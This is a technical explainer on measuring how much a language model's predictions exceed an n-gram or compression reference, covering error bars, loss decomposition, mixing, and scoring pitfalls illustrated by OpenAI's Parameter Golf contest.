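To compare the language model with the reference model, the auditor computes both models' losses on the same text and subtracts one list of losses from the other. It is harder to decide how to align the lists and which baseline to measure them against, and to estimate how much of the result could be due to chance in the choice of test documents.

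### From a text to an average

The auditor first settles the exact bytes of the test text, including capitals and line breaks, and records where each document begins and ends. If certain characters would distort the results, the auditor can exclude their losses from the totals but should keep the characters in the context, so that later predictions still depend on the real text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Byte Language Models* for one family of models that had very high losses on tabs, line breaks and curly brackets, possibly because a filter had removed most of them from the training data.

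The auditor then runs both models on the text. Both must have the same earlier text available at every position, even if a five-gram model uses only the last four tokens. Language models have a maximum context length, so the auditor may have to cut long documents into pieces. The first tokens of each piece then have high losses, because little text precedes them. The auditor can mostly avoid this by overlapping the pieces and counting only the losses in the second half of each, which takes about twice the computing time.

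The residual gain also depends on the length of the pieces. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four language models on web text and found that the average loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context. An auditor comparing the same language model with the same five-gram reference will therefore find a smaller residual gain on pieces of 2,000 characters than on pieces of 10,000.

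The next step is to align the units. They already match if the reference counts tokens from the language model's own tokenizer, which is the best choice where possible. A byte-level compressor such as PPM gives a loss for each byte, so the auditor adds up the losses for the bytes in each token.

The sum differs slightly from a token's loss. A byte model's probability for the letters *the* covers every continuation, including *then* and *there*. If the tokenizer has separate tokens for those words, the probability of the token *the* excludes them. The byte model's loss on *the* is therefore slightly too low, and its loss on the next byte is correspondingly higher because some of the probability there goes to *n* and *r*. These differences shift bits between neighbouring tokens and cancel out over a whole document.

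Going from tokens to bytes or characters is harder and takes much more computation than adding up byte losses, because a token model gives no direct probability for part of a token. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), a study of typing aids for people who cannot speak, recovers character probabilities by searching through the token sequences that fit the text so far. This took 79 milliseconds per character on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for an n-gram model.

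An n-gram model of whole words also needs a way to encode words that its corpus lacks. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) uses a second n-gram model to spell out unseen units, and adds the bits for the spelling to the loss. Without such a rule, the reference could encode every unfamiliar name as "unknown word" in only a few bits, while the language model had to produce the letters.

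For each token, the auditor subtracts the language model's loss from the reference's. Most software gives losses in natural logarithms, so the auditor divides them by 0.693 to convert them to bits. The sum of the differences divided by the number of bytes is the average residual gain in bits per byte.

### How certain the average is

Another set of documents would have given a different average, so the result needs an error bar. Running both models on the same text makes the error bar smaller, because the models tend to have high losses on the same tokens. If their losses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average difference is half what it would be if each model ran on a separate text.

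A more serious matter is that tokens from the same document are not independent. A document about an obscure chess opening may have a high residual gain from beginning to end. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the standard correction, called a clustered standard error, for test questions that come in groups. It carries over directly to tokens in documents:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

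Here d_ic is the residual gain on token i of document c, d̄ is the average over all n tokens, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of one document. If a document's tokens all deviate from the average in the same direction, the inner sum is large, and its square adds a lot to the total. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the standard error that ignored the grouping.

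Documents have many more tokens than that, so the correction can be larger. Suppose a test has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the residual gain has a standard deviation of 3 bits across tokens and 0.5 bits across document averages. Treating the 100,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of about 0.01 bits. The correct standard error, computed from the document averages, is 0.5 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.05 bits.

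Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a plain average, but not for complicated estimators. Resampling is simpler here because a gain per byte is a ratio of two totals from documents of different lengths, and some of the results below are ratios of differences. The auditor draws 200 documents at random with replacement from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then recomputes the final figure, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw must use the same documents for both models. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such paired and clustered comparisons.

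The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test documents. Building the reference from another corpus could change the result by more than the interval's width.

### Dividing up the loss

To say how much the counts account for, the auditor also needs a cruder predictor as a baseline. Its loss then divides into three parts:

baseline loss = (baseline loss − reference loss) + (reference loss − model loss) + model loss

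The first bracket is the improvement that the counts account for, the second is the residual gain, and the last term is the language model's remaining loss. The equation is true for any three predictors because the added terms cancel.

Here is an invented example with six tokens.

| Token | Reference loss (bits) | Language model loss (bits) | Residual gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
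| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 13 |

If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 16 bits per token, or 96 bits in total. The equation becomes 96 = 75 + 13 + 8. The language model improves on the uniform guess by 88 bits, and the reference accounts for 75 of them, or 85%.

The auditor could equally well start from a unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context. Suppose its loss is 45 bits. The equation becomes 45 = 24 + 13 + 8, and the reference accounts for 24 of 37 bits, or 65%. The reference and the language model are unchanged, but with the uniform baseline, the bits attributed to the reference included another 51 that come from knowing which tokens are common.

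A percentage of this kind means little unless the auditor also states the baseline. The residual gain is 13 bits in both cases, so it is the better figure to report first.

The same conversion works for published results. *N-gram Is Back* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) trained a five-gram model and a GPT-2 network from scratch on the same 101 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models' perplexities per word on the test text were 116.4 and 22.2, which correspond to losses of 6.9 and 4.5 bits. A uniform guess over the 260,000 words in the vocabulary has a loss of 18 bits. Against that baseline, the five-gram model accounts for 82% of the network's improvement and leaves a residual gain of 2.4 bits per word.

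The average gain doesn't show which tokens the gain comes from. In the invented example the average is 2.2 bits per token, but no token has a gain close to that. Tokens 3 and 6 together account for all 13 bits, and the small gain on token 1 cancels the small loss on token 5, where the reference does better than the language model. An auditor should therefore keep the whole list of gains and look at the highest and lowest values.

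Li and colleagues found a similar unevenness. They sorted their validation sentences by the five-gram model's perplexity and divided them into five equal groups. The five-gram model came close to GPT-2 in three groups and was slightly ahead in the easiest one. The sorting exaggerates that last result, since some sentences are in the easiest group only because the five-gram model happened to predict them well. Sorting by the average of the two models' losses would be fairer.

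### What remains in the model's own loss

The last term of the equation, 8 bits in the example, is partly unpredictability in the text itself, since nobody could know for certain what name a novelist will choose for a character. The rest is the language model's error, which a better model would avoid. To separate the two, the auditor would need the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictable part alone. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, and a model's average loss gives only an upper bound on it.

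Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text kept falling as the context grew, while the loss on poetry seemed to approach a plateau. Three of their four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters of context. These models may all have been close to the lowest possible loss, but they could also share errors, because they have the same basic design and learned from similar text.

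Another check compares a model's loss with its own uncertainty, meaning the average loss it would have if its probabilities were right. The two figures agreed closely at long contexts in three of the four models. Scheibner and colleagues note that a very accurate model would show this agreement, but that there are other possible explanations. For example, a model that always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 when predicting π has an uncertainty of 3.32 bits per digit, and its loss is the same. A short program can predict every digit, so all of that loss is error.

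Extrapolating to larger models doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues fitted their models' losses to a common formula:

L = E + A/M^α + B/V^β

Here M is the amount of computation per token, V is the amount of training text, and the other symbols on the right are constants to fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation and text. Fitted values of E are not reliable estimates of the test documents' entropy. They ranged from 0.815 to 0.874 bits per byte across eight ways of training, even though the documents, and therefore their entropy, were the same each time.

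### Why the residual gain does not need the entropy

The unknown entropy disappears when the auditor subtracts one loss from the other. In a given context, let q(x) be the true probability that the next token is x, and let r(x) and m(x) be the probabilities from the reference and the language model. The expected loss of the reference splits into two sums:

−Σ q(x) log₂ r(x) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x) + Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x) / r(x))

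The first sum on the right is the entropy. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(text‖reference), and it is the average number of extra bits that result from using r in place of q. The language model's loss splits in the same way, with the same entropy. Subtracting gives

average residual gain = KL(text‖reference) − KL(text‖model)

The auditor can therefore measure how much closer the language model is to the text than the reference is, without knowing how far either is from it. A residual gain of two bits could mean that the reference has a divergence of two bits and the model zero, or that the reference has five and the model three. A finite test set gives an estimate of this difference, with the error bar described above.

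The residual gain measures how much lower the language model's loss is than the reference's, so it can be zero even when the two models predict very differently. Suppose the next token is *yes* or *no* with equal probability, the reference gives *yes* a probability of 0.9, and the language model gives it 0.1. Both have an expected loss of 1.74 bits, so the residual gain is zero, but KL(model‖reference) is 2.54 bits. The two measures agree when the language model's probabilities match the true probabilities of the text, but otherwise either one can be larger.

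An average residual gain near zero is poor evidence that a network behaves like a table of counts. To test that, the auditor should also compute KL(model‖reference), which requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. This divergence measures how much the predictions differ but doesn't show which model is more accurate.

### Mixing the models to find missed statistics

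On token 5 of the example, the reference did better than the language model. A few such tokens could be luck, but many of them might mean that the language model has failed to learn some simple statistics. A mixture can test for this, in the form that Liu and colleagues used to improve neural models:

p = λ × reference + (1 − λ) × model

After choosing the weight λ on separate text, the auditor measures the mixture's loss on the test text. If this loss is clearly lower than the language model's, the counts contain information useful for prediction that the language model did not capture.

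Mixing in the reference with weight λ raises the loss on a token by at most −log₂(1 − λ), or 0.15 bits for a weight of 0.1. This happens when the reference gives the actual token no probability. If the reference gives the token twice the language model's probability, the same weight lowers the loss by 0.14 bits.

The auditor can also tell whether any weight would help without trying different weights. For each token, the auditor divides the reference's probability by the language model's, then averages these ratios. If the average is more than one, some small weight lowers the loss. Otherwise no weight does, because the slope of the average log-probability at λ = 0 is the average ratio minus one (in natural logarithms), and the curve can only bend downwards from there. In the example, the ratios are 1/2, 1, 1/256, 1, 2 and 1/32. Their average is 0.76, so mixing doesn't help, and a weight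 of 0.1 would raise the total loss from 8 bits to 8.23.

If the language model's probabilities matched the text exactly, the expected ratio would be the sum of the reference's probabilities over the vocabulary, which is one. An average clearly above one therefore shows that the language model has missed something, provided that the reference is normalised. If the average isn't clearly above one, the language model may still have large errors that this reference doesn't correct. A few very high ratios can dominate the average, so it needs an error bar computed by resampling documents.

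The study of typing aids includes such a test, using a mixture of a character n-gram model built for short everyday messages and a general language model of about 350 million parameters. The best weight for the n-gram model was 0.12 on spoken-style messages and 0.29 on written ones, and the perplexity per character fell from 2.30 to 2.28. After further training of the language model on conversational text, the best weights were only 0.04 and 0.03, and mixing no longer improved the perplexity of 2.10. The n-gram model had therefore helped mostly because the language model had been trained on too little text of this kind, not because such networks are unable to learn the patterns it captured.

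The n-gram model's weight of 0.29 came with an improvement of about 0.01 bits per character. The weight does not mean that the n-gram model made the better prediction 29% of the time.

A badly chosen weight can hide how useful a reference model is. When Li and colleagues directly interpolated their five-gram model with GPT-2, perplexity rose from 22.2 for GPT-2 alone to 60.2. This increase of 1.4 bits per word is possible only if the five-gram model has a heavy weight. A weight of zero would have kept perplexity at 22.2, so the result is weak evidence about whether a small weight would have helped.

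More recent work finds that counts can still help neural models. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of entries to an OpenAI leaderboard, found that blending in n-gram predictions was the only technique with a clear gain among already competitive entries. In *The Count*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) mixed counts from the Dolma 3 training collection with the predictions of transformers, the usual design for language models. They took the eight highest-scoring next tokens under stupid backoff and, if the scores added up to more than one, scaled them to sum to one before mixing.

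### Training a network on top of n-gram scores

Instead of comparing two finished models, a researcher can build the n-gram model into a new network from the start. Li and colleagues did this by keeping the n-gram probabilities r(x) fixed and training a network to produce a correction score s(x) for each possible next token:

P(x) = r(x)^α × e^s(x) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and α, tuned on validation text, sets how strongly the n-gram probabilities count. Suppose α is 1 and there are only two possible tokens, to which the n-gram model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two tokens should be equally likely, the network only has to multiply the second token's probability by four. If 0.8 and 0.2 are already right, it can leave both unchanged.

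Training adjusts the weights most where the combined prediction is poor. A token that the n-gram model predicts well already has a low loss and so has little effect on the network, which therefore learns more from the harder tokens.

With α at 1, the combined model's residual gain over its n-gram part on each token is the correction score, converted to bits, minus log₂ Z. Each prediction then splits into two factors, one from the counts and one from the network, that a person can print side by side.

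The improvement was modest. GPT-2's perplexity fell from 22.2 to 21.3, a saving of 0.06 bits per word, and a stronger network's fell from 18.9 to 18.2. A test on five kinds of text, from law to film subtitles, is more interesting for an audit. A single network paired with a different five-gram model for each kind had an average perplexity of 35.3. An ordinary GPT-2 trained on all five together reached 40.9, and further training on each kind separately lowered this to 34.4. The five-gram counts could therefore supply most of what the network would otherwise have had to learn about each kind of text.

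None of this shows that training on top of the counts is better than adding them afterwards. Li and colleagues compared their method with a poorly weighted average, not with multiplying the probabilities in the same way after the network was trained. Magnusson and colleagues made that comparison with a model of 190 million weights and found that training with the counts was no better than mixing them in at the end, whether they averaged the probabilities or multiplied them.

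Supplying the counts as an input worked better. Magnusson and colleagues looked up the most frequent next tokens after the current context and added a weighted sum of those tokens' internal representations to the network's input. Ordinary transformers would have needed 46% to 89% more training computation to reach the same loss. This suggests that much of the training of networks of up to about 1.3 billion weights goes to learning statistics that a table could supply. But the table covered the entire collection, while the largest network was trained on only about 51 billion tokens of it, so some of the benefit may come from text outside the network's training data.

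The main limitation for an auditor is that residual training produces a new network and does not divide up the predictions of an existing one. The split is also less clean than the formula suggests, because the network receives the same context as the n-gram model and can relearn some of the same statistics.

### How token size changes the picture

The number of predictions the reference accounts for depends on what counts as one prediction. Wang and colleagues trained two models with about a billion weights each, one that predicts single bytes and one that predicts tokens averaging 4.6 bytes. They looked at how the loss is spread over a text's bytes, dividing each token's loss equally among its bytes.

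| Loss on the byte | Byte model (% of bytes) | Token model (% of bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 bits | 23.3 | 1.5 |
| Below 0.1 bits | 56.6 | 16.3 |
| Above 4 bits | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Above 8 bits | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses over the stretches of text that form tokens, the result closely matched the token model's losses. Most of the difference between the two therefore comes from how the text is grouped. The byte model seems to find most of the text trivial and the rest very hard because the first byte of a word is often hard to predict, as the first letter was for Shannon's subject, and the others are then easy. A token combines these bytes into one prediction of medium difficulty.

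The position of token boundaries matters as well as token length. Cutting the text into fixed groups of four bytes reproduced the token model's losses less well, because these groups often begin mid-word. But four common tokenizers put most of their boundaries in the same places, so switching between them makes little difference here.

Suppose the reference's losses on the four bytes of *Lima* are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the language model's are 7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An auditor who counts a prediction as explained when the two losses are within one bit of each other would call three of the four bytes explained. If *Lima* is a single token, the losses are 12 and 8 bits, and the auditor would call the only prediction unexplained, although the residual gain is four bits in both cases.

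Wang and colleagues also prove that tokenizing a text leaves its total entropy unchanged, as long as the original bytes can be recovered. But entropy is only part of a model's loss. In their experiments, byte models had lower loss than token models with the same number of weights, but higher loss than token models trained with the same amount of computation. The residual gains of two language models can therefore differ because of their tokenizers.

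The uniform baseline changes too. If the six tokens of the earlier example cover 24 bytes, a uniform guess over bytes has a loss of 192 bits instead of 96. The reference then accounts for 171 of 184 bits, or 93%, compared with 85% for the same two models with a uniform guess over tokens.

Totals in bits avoid most of these difficulties. Whole words are usually a better unit than bytes for sorting and reading individual predictions, because a large gain on the first letter of *Lima* is hard to interpret without the rest of the name.

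## Errors that distort the comparison, and checks for them

A bug can make a model's computed loss much lower than its true loss. If the bug is in the reference model, the residual gain is too small and the counts seem to explain more than they do. If it is in the language model's loss calculation, the residual gain is too large. Either error can be mistaken for a real finding, so the auditor needs checks that don't depend on whether the number looks plausible.

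### The Parameter Golf contest

Many such errors were discovered in Parameter Golf, a public contest that OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants competed to build the model with the lowest loss on a fixed sample of web text, about 150 million bytes long. The model's weights and code together could not exceed 16 million bytes, and training had to finish within ten minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. The starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte, and the best accepted entry reached about 1.057.

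According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people submitted more than 2,000 entries, and the vast majority used AI coding agents. When an invalid entry had an unusually strong score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. The organisers could not inspect every entry by hand, so they built an AI tool to flag entries for human review.

The rules allowed a program to learn from test text it had already scored, so many entrants added an n-gram table, or cache, that started empty, filled during the test, and contributed to the network's predictions. On 27 March, the contest's *Pull requests* list on GitHub, which shows proposed contributions, included claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035 bits per byte. At the lower score, the entire test text would fit into about 53 bits, or less than seven bytes.

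Participants and organisers worked out explicit conditions for a valid score only during the contest. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by the participant leon2k2k2k, lists them. A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens, its probabilities must sum to one, the program must score a piece of text before learning from it, and it may score each token only once.

In arithmetic coding, the decoder can rebuild the text only if the model's probabilities for the next token meet two conditions. They must be calculated without using that token, because the decoder doesn't have it yet. They must also add up to no more than one, because otherwise the intervals for different tokens overlap and the decoder can't determine which token the encoded number stands for. An auditor can therefore catch several errors at once by actually compressing a sample of the text, decoding it, and comparing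 the result with the original.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Most of the suspicious caches used hashing to save memory. They converted each context, and each context combined with the token that followed it, to a number that selects one of a few million counters. Different sequences sometimes share a counter (a collision), so their counts are combined.

To score a token, the program looks up one counter for the context and another for the context followed by that token, then divides the second count by the first. Suppose the context has occurred four times and the token has never followed it, but unrelated sequences have raised the second counter to three. The program gives the token a probability of 3/4, a loss of only 0.4 bits.

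The contest's original vocabulary had 1,024 tokens, but the program looked up only the actual token's counter. The other 1,023 counters would have held similar leftovers. With an average count of three, the counts would total 3,072 and the "probabilities" would add up to 768 instead of 1. Dividing by the correct total gives the actual token a probability of 3/3,072, or 1/1,024. The loss is then ten bits, the same as for a uniform guess.

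The infini-gram engine also looks up only the actual token, but this causes no error because its counts are exact, so the counts of all possible next tokens add up to the count of the context. When collisions change the counts, the two totals no longer match.

The competition entry *0.8128 BPB* (shinegami-2002, 2026) used hashed tables with about four million counters each, and its score fell from 1.1218 bits per byte for the network alone to 0.8128. A reviewer found that the lookup key included the actual next token, and noted that the program had found a match for 99.994% of tokens. The match rate is weak evidence of a leak, because a table that can fall back to a single preceding token will find a match almost everywhere. The lookup key in the code is much better evidence, and one of the organisers had already ruled that caches of this design leak the test text.

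Another entrant tried to fix the problem and failed. Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, looked up the counts for all 1,024 tokens, and the score rose from 0.2722 to 0.3922. Idan3011 described the new probabilities as normalised and the increase as the part of the earlier gain that came from inflated probabilities. But the program still used the wrong denominator:

p = (count of actual token + 2 × network's probability) / (count of context + 2)

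*Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) replaced the context count with the sum of the 1,024 counts and reran the program. The score rose from 0.3922 to 1.5134, which is worse than the 1.1478 the network scored alone. Idan3011 confirmed the error, attributed the whole gain to collisions and closed the entry.

The corrected score also shows that the table was close to useless. The program gave it half the weight in the mixture, which can add at most one bit per token to the score, or 0.41 bits per byte at about 2.4 bytes per token. The actual increase was 0.37 bits per byte. Exact counts without collisions might have done better.

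To catch this fault, an auditor can choose a few hundred positions at random and, at each one, add up the probabilities of every possible next token. The total should be one, apart from rounding. The check has to use the same code that produces the losses, because Idan3011's program collected all 1,024 counts and then ignored them in the division. Another test is to enlarge the hash table, which reduces collisions. If the loss then rises sharply, collisions were probably producing the gain.

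In *Parameter Golf*, their analysis of the contest, Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 entries that scored below 0.9 bits per byte because they suspected leakage from the test text. Among the 429 remaining entries that scored below 1.10, those with n-gram backoff averaged 0.080 bits per byte less than the others, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.10. The two researchers concluded that n-gram blending helped even competitive entries.

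However, this gain probably includes some of the same errors. All 429 entries scored below 1.10, so an average gain of 0.080 means the entries with n-gram backoff averaged below 1.02. No score that OpenAI verified was that low. The average must therefore depend on unverified scores, and a cut-off at 0.9 does not remove faulty entries that scored slightly above it. Counts helped a little when entrants used them correctly. According to leon2k2k2k, the final record still included a valid n-gram component that used contexts of 16 tokens.

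### Converting token probabilities to bytes

PPM predicts bytes, while the contest's networks predicted tokens. To mix the two, entrants divided each token's loss evenly among its bytes, so a token of n bytes with probability p gave each byte a probability of p^(1/n). Wang and colleagues also divided losses evenly, but only to describe how loss is spread over a text, which is harmless. A mixture needs a proper probability distribution at every byte, and even division doesn't guarantee one.

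*PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, illustrates the problem with three tokens. Two are two bytes long, begin with *a*, and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte *b*, with a probability of 0.5. The scoring takes the square root of each two-byte token's probability, which is 0.5, so together they give *a* a probability of 1. Adding the 0.5 for *b* brings the total to 1.5, but the probabilities should sum to 1.

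The correct method adds up whole token probabilities. If π stands for the bytes of the current token so far, then

P(next byte is b) = (total probability of tokens beginning with πb) / (total probability of tokens beginning with π)

In the example, *a* and *b* get 0.5 each. When the network is used alone, both methods give the same total loss for a complete token, so the fault is easy to overlook. The totals differ when the network is combined with PPM. leon2k2k2k worked through the token " today", including its leading space, in a sentence from the test text. The table gives the losses converted to bits.

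| Byte | Network, spread evenly | Network, correct | Mixed with PPM, spread evenly | Mixed with PPM, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 2.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| t | 2.13 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| o | 2.13 | 3.45 | 2.18 | 3.37 |
| d | 2.13 | 7.13 | 2.28 | 7.22 |
| a | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| y | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total | 12.77 | 12.77 | 7.01 | 13.02 |

The network gave almost all its probability to the space, and to *ay* after *tod*. Spreading the token's loss evenly still assigns two bits to each of those three bytes. PPM also predicts them well, so it appears to remove loss that the network never had. On this token, it seems to save 5.8 bits but actually adds 0.2.

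On the full test, the network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM appeared to lower this to 1.032, but with correct byte probabilities the mixture scored 1.121. In the history, leon2k2k2k concludes that PPM gives no gain over the network. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the experiment used only one set of mixing rules, taken from an entry with the faulty scoring.

Participants argued for some time about whether such entries were valid. *Legality clarification*, a request for a ruling, said the rules could require the probabilities to sum to one either over tokens or over the 256 possible bytes. The entries failed the first requirement. The request assumed that they met the second, but the example above shows that they did not.

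One of the strongest entries in *Record*, joshuaswanson, scored 0.943, against 1.101 for its network alone. In an audit note, an organiser judged it invalid as a record because the program did not define normalised probabilities over all possible next tokens before the actual token was known. The organiser also objected that the entrant seemed to have chosen PPM's settings by trying many combinations on the test text. Tuning four settings on 150 million bytes leaves little room for overfitting, so the faulty probabilities were probably the more serious problem. An auditor should still tune on separate text, because a smaller test would give less protection against overfitting.

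An auditor who wants only the residual gain can skip this conversion and sum PPM's byte losses instead.

### Counting the bytes

Bits per byte can also be wrong when every probability is right, if the program miscounts the bytes it divides by. One contest entry counted each of 27 single-byte tokens as three bytes. In *Non-record*, andrewbaggio1 reran the entry's code with corrected counts, and its score rose from 0.949 to 1.129 bits per byte. The loss per token hardly changed, going from 2.78 to 2.76 bits.

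andrewbaggio1 attributes 93% of the difference to byte accounting. The published breakdown assigns 0.133 of the 0.180 bits to byte counts and another 0.037 to differences in the test text and its token boundaries, so about three quarters would be a fairer figure for the counts alone.

This error can be caught in seconds by adding up the byte counts of all tokens and comparing the total with the size of the original file. The published losses and token totals imply a test text of about 183 million bytes before the correction and 153 million after it. joshuaswanson's entry reports 152.6 million bytes for the same test set. Decoding the text would not have exposed the mistake, because the tokens and their probabilities were unaffected.

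### Learning from the test text

A program can use the token it is supposed to predict without storing it in a table. One n-gram component in the contest raised the probabilities of likely next tokens, but it first checked whether the actual next token continued a word or began a new one. It could then leave the probabilities unchanged when raising them would have favored the wrong tokens. Later entrants removed the parts that made this check. Choosing the best of several counting rules after seeing the model's answer can mislead an auditor in a similar way.

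Scoring the text in two passes causes a related error. The entry by aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record*, scored the test text while building an n-gram table, then rescored early sections with the full table. It reported 0.118 bits per byte, compared with 1.160 for its network. The organisers closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens already in the table. Because that pass rescored only early sections, it can hardly explain the whole drop, and faulty probabilities may also have contributed.

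A reference model that follows all the rules can still make a comparison unfair. Suppose PPM reads 1,000 test documents in a row and keeps its counts throughout. By the last document, it has learned from the other 999, while a language model with frozen weights has only the current document in its context. As the test goes on, PPM's loss will tend to fall and the residual gain will shrink, for reasons unrelated to what either model learned before the test.

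If the reference compressor carries its counts from one document to the next, a document's loss can depend on which documents came before it. The auditor can detect this by rerunning the compressor with the documents in a different order and checking whether their individual losses change. Resetting the counts to their initial values at the start of each document prevents the problem, and the compressor still keeps what it learned from any text used to build those initial values.

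Instead of resetting the reference, an auditor can let the language model learn during the test too. OpenAI accepted an entry that scored each section, then trained a small set of added weights on it, and discarded the changes at the end of each document. This makes the comparison more equal, but the auditor then measures an adapted model instead of the one people use. For most audits, resetting the reference is the better choice.

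### Unequal context windows

The contest also showed how much context matters. The starting program cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so each token had about 512 tokens of context on average. Overlapping blocks that moved forward 64 tokens at a time gave each scored token at least 960. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this lowered the loss by 0.032 bits per byte with no change to the model, though it took 16 times as many runs of the network.

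That is about a fifth of the improvement between the starting model and their best verified entry. An auditor who runs PPM continuously through a document but cuts the language model's input into separate blocks could therefore underestimate the residual gain by a similar amount. The exact amount depends on the model and the block length.

If a plot of the average residual gain by position within a block starts low and then climbs, the language model probably lacks context at the start of each block. The same plot can reveal errors at document boundaries. In the contest's last week, participants corrected an off-by-one error in handling the marker that begins each document. The error had distorted the losses of documents that started near the edge of a block.

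### Test text in the reference's corpus

A default setting can contaminate the training data with test documents. On the last day of the contest, several entries beat the record of 1.0576, with scores as low as 1.043. In a history of the contest, leon2k2k2k traces these scores to a data-preparation script that many entrants had copied. By default, the script reserved only 10,000 of the 50,000 test documents for testing, so the other 40,000 went into the training data.

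The contamination had an effect of only 0.01 to 0.015 bits per byte, probably because small networks trained for ten minutes memorise little. An n-gram model with unlimited context would have reproduced the same 40,000 documents almost word for word. Contamination can therefore invalidate a reference model's score even when it barely affects a language model's.

Liu and colleagues filtered the Pile, their reference corpus, before measuring how well the ∞-gram model predicted the Pile's validation and test text. They removed every training document whose n-grams overlapped too much with that text. Otherwise, the model could have copied the text from the same document in its corpus. They acknowledge that the definition of contamination can vary, because an identical sentence may be a leak or a quotation that would also occur in ordinary use.

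Other projects use different criteria. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes every 50-character stretch that starts at a word in a test item and calculates the share that also occurs in the corpus. The item is classed as clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious if it is in between. The filter for the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another set of open models, describes a filter with the same kind of weighting that requires matches of eight tokens instead of the default five. The report also notes that this filter will miss paraphrases and translations.

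Each of these rules affects the audit's result. Suppose half of a court ruling consists of a statute that many documents in the corpus quote. A strict filter removes those documents, so the reference can no longer predict the statute. If the language model trained on them, its knowledge of the statute is counted as residual gain. A lenient filter may keep an earlier draft of the ruling. The reference can then copy whole pages from the draft, which makes the residual gain too small.

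The auditor should calculate the residual gain under at least two filtering rules, one strict and one lenient. If the results are close, the choice of rule matters little for that test. The auditor can also look for long runs in which the effective n rises by one with every token, which mean the reference is following a single match through the corpus. Reading the matched document usually shows whether it is a copy or a quotation. To test the filter itself, the auditor can add a few test documents to a copy of the corpus and check whether the filter removes them.

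Filtering the reference model's corpus leaves the language model's training data unchanged. If that data is secret, the safest test text is writing that first appeared after both models' data was collected, though new documents can still quote old ones.

### Checks to include in an audit report

- The sum of the probabilities over all possible next tokens, with the number of positions checked and the largest deviation from one.
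- The result of compressing and decoding a sample of the text with the reference model.
- The total number of bytes according to the tokenizer, next to the size of the original file.
- The method for any conversion between token and byte probabilities.
- Whether each model learns during the test, when it resets, and how much the reference's loss changes when the documents are in a different order.
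- The context available to each model, with the average residual gain by position in the block.
- The overlap rule, the number of documents it removed, and the residual gain under a stricter and a more lenient rule.
- The text on which the auditor chose the settings and mixing weights.

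## How much of a language model's behaviour simple statistics account for

Several groups have used different measures of how closely predictions based on counts match a neural network's. Some compared the two models' losses. Others measured how often the models agree on the most likely next token, or how much of the variation in the network's probabilities a formula based on counts can reproduce.

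These measures can differ widely. Suppose the counts and the network both rank the actual next token first, but the counts give it a probability of 0.4 and the network gives it 0.9. They agree on the top token, yet the residual gain is about 1.2 bits. Or suppose the network's loss on every word is half the reference's. A straight line then predicts the network's losses perfectly from the reference's, so the variance explained is 100%, although the network needs only half as many bits.

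### Gaps in bits per byte

Tacconelli wanted to compare losses on text that a language model could not have memorised, so he compressed a technical report that the British government published in October 2025. SmolLM2, one of the language models he tested, came out a year earlier.

| Program | What makes the predictions | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | repeated strings | 2.189 |
| xz | repeated strings | 1.739 |
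| CMIX | over 2,000 context models and a neural network that learns from the file | 1.148 |
| FineZip | SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 0.977 |
| ts_zip | RWKV, 169 million weights | 0.964 |

ts_zip's language model uses 1.2 fewer bits per byte than gzip but only 0.18 fewer than CMIX, so CMIX closes 85% of the gap between gzip and the language model. However, CMIX is far from transparent, and part of its advantage over gzip comes from its own neural network. The government has also published earlier editions of the report being compressed, so the language models may have trained on similar wording.

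The gap also depends on the length of the file, because CMIX starts with no statistics and learns them from the file. On a 152-kilobyte copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, CMIX needs 1.63 bits per byte and ts_zip 1.14, a gap of 0.49. On the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, they need about 1.17 and 1.11, a gap of 0.06. The texts are of different kinds, and both language models were probably trained on them, but most of the change comes from CMIX. An auditor who tests short documents should therefore build the compressor's initial counts from a corpus. Otherwise, much of the residual gain will come from the compressor having too little text to learn from.

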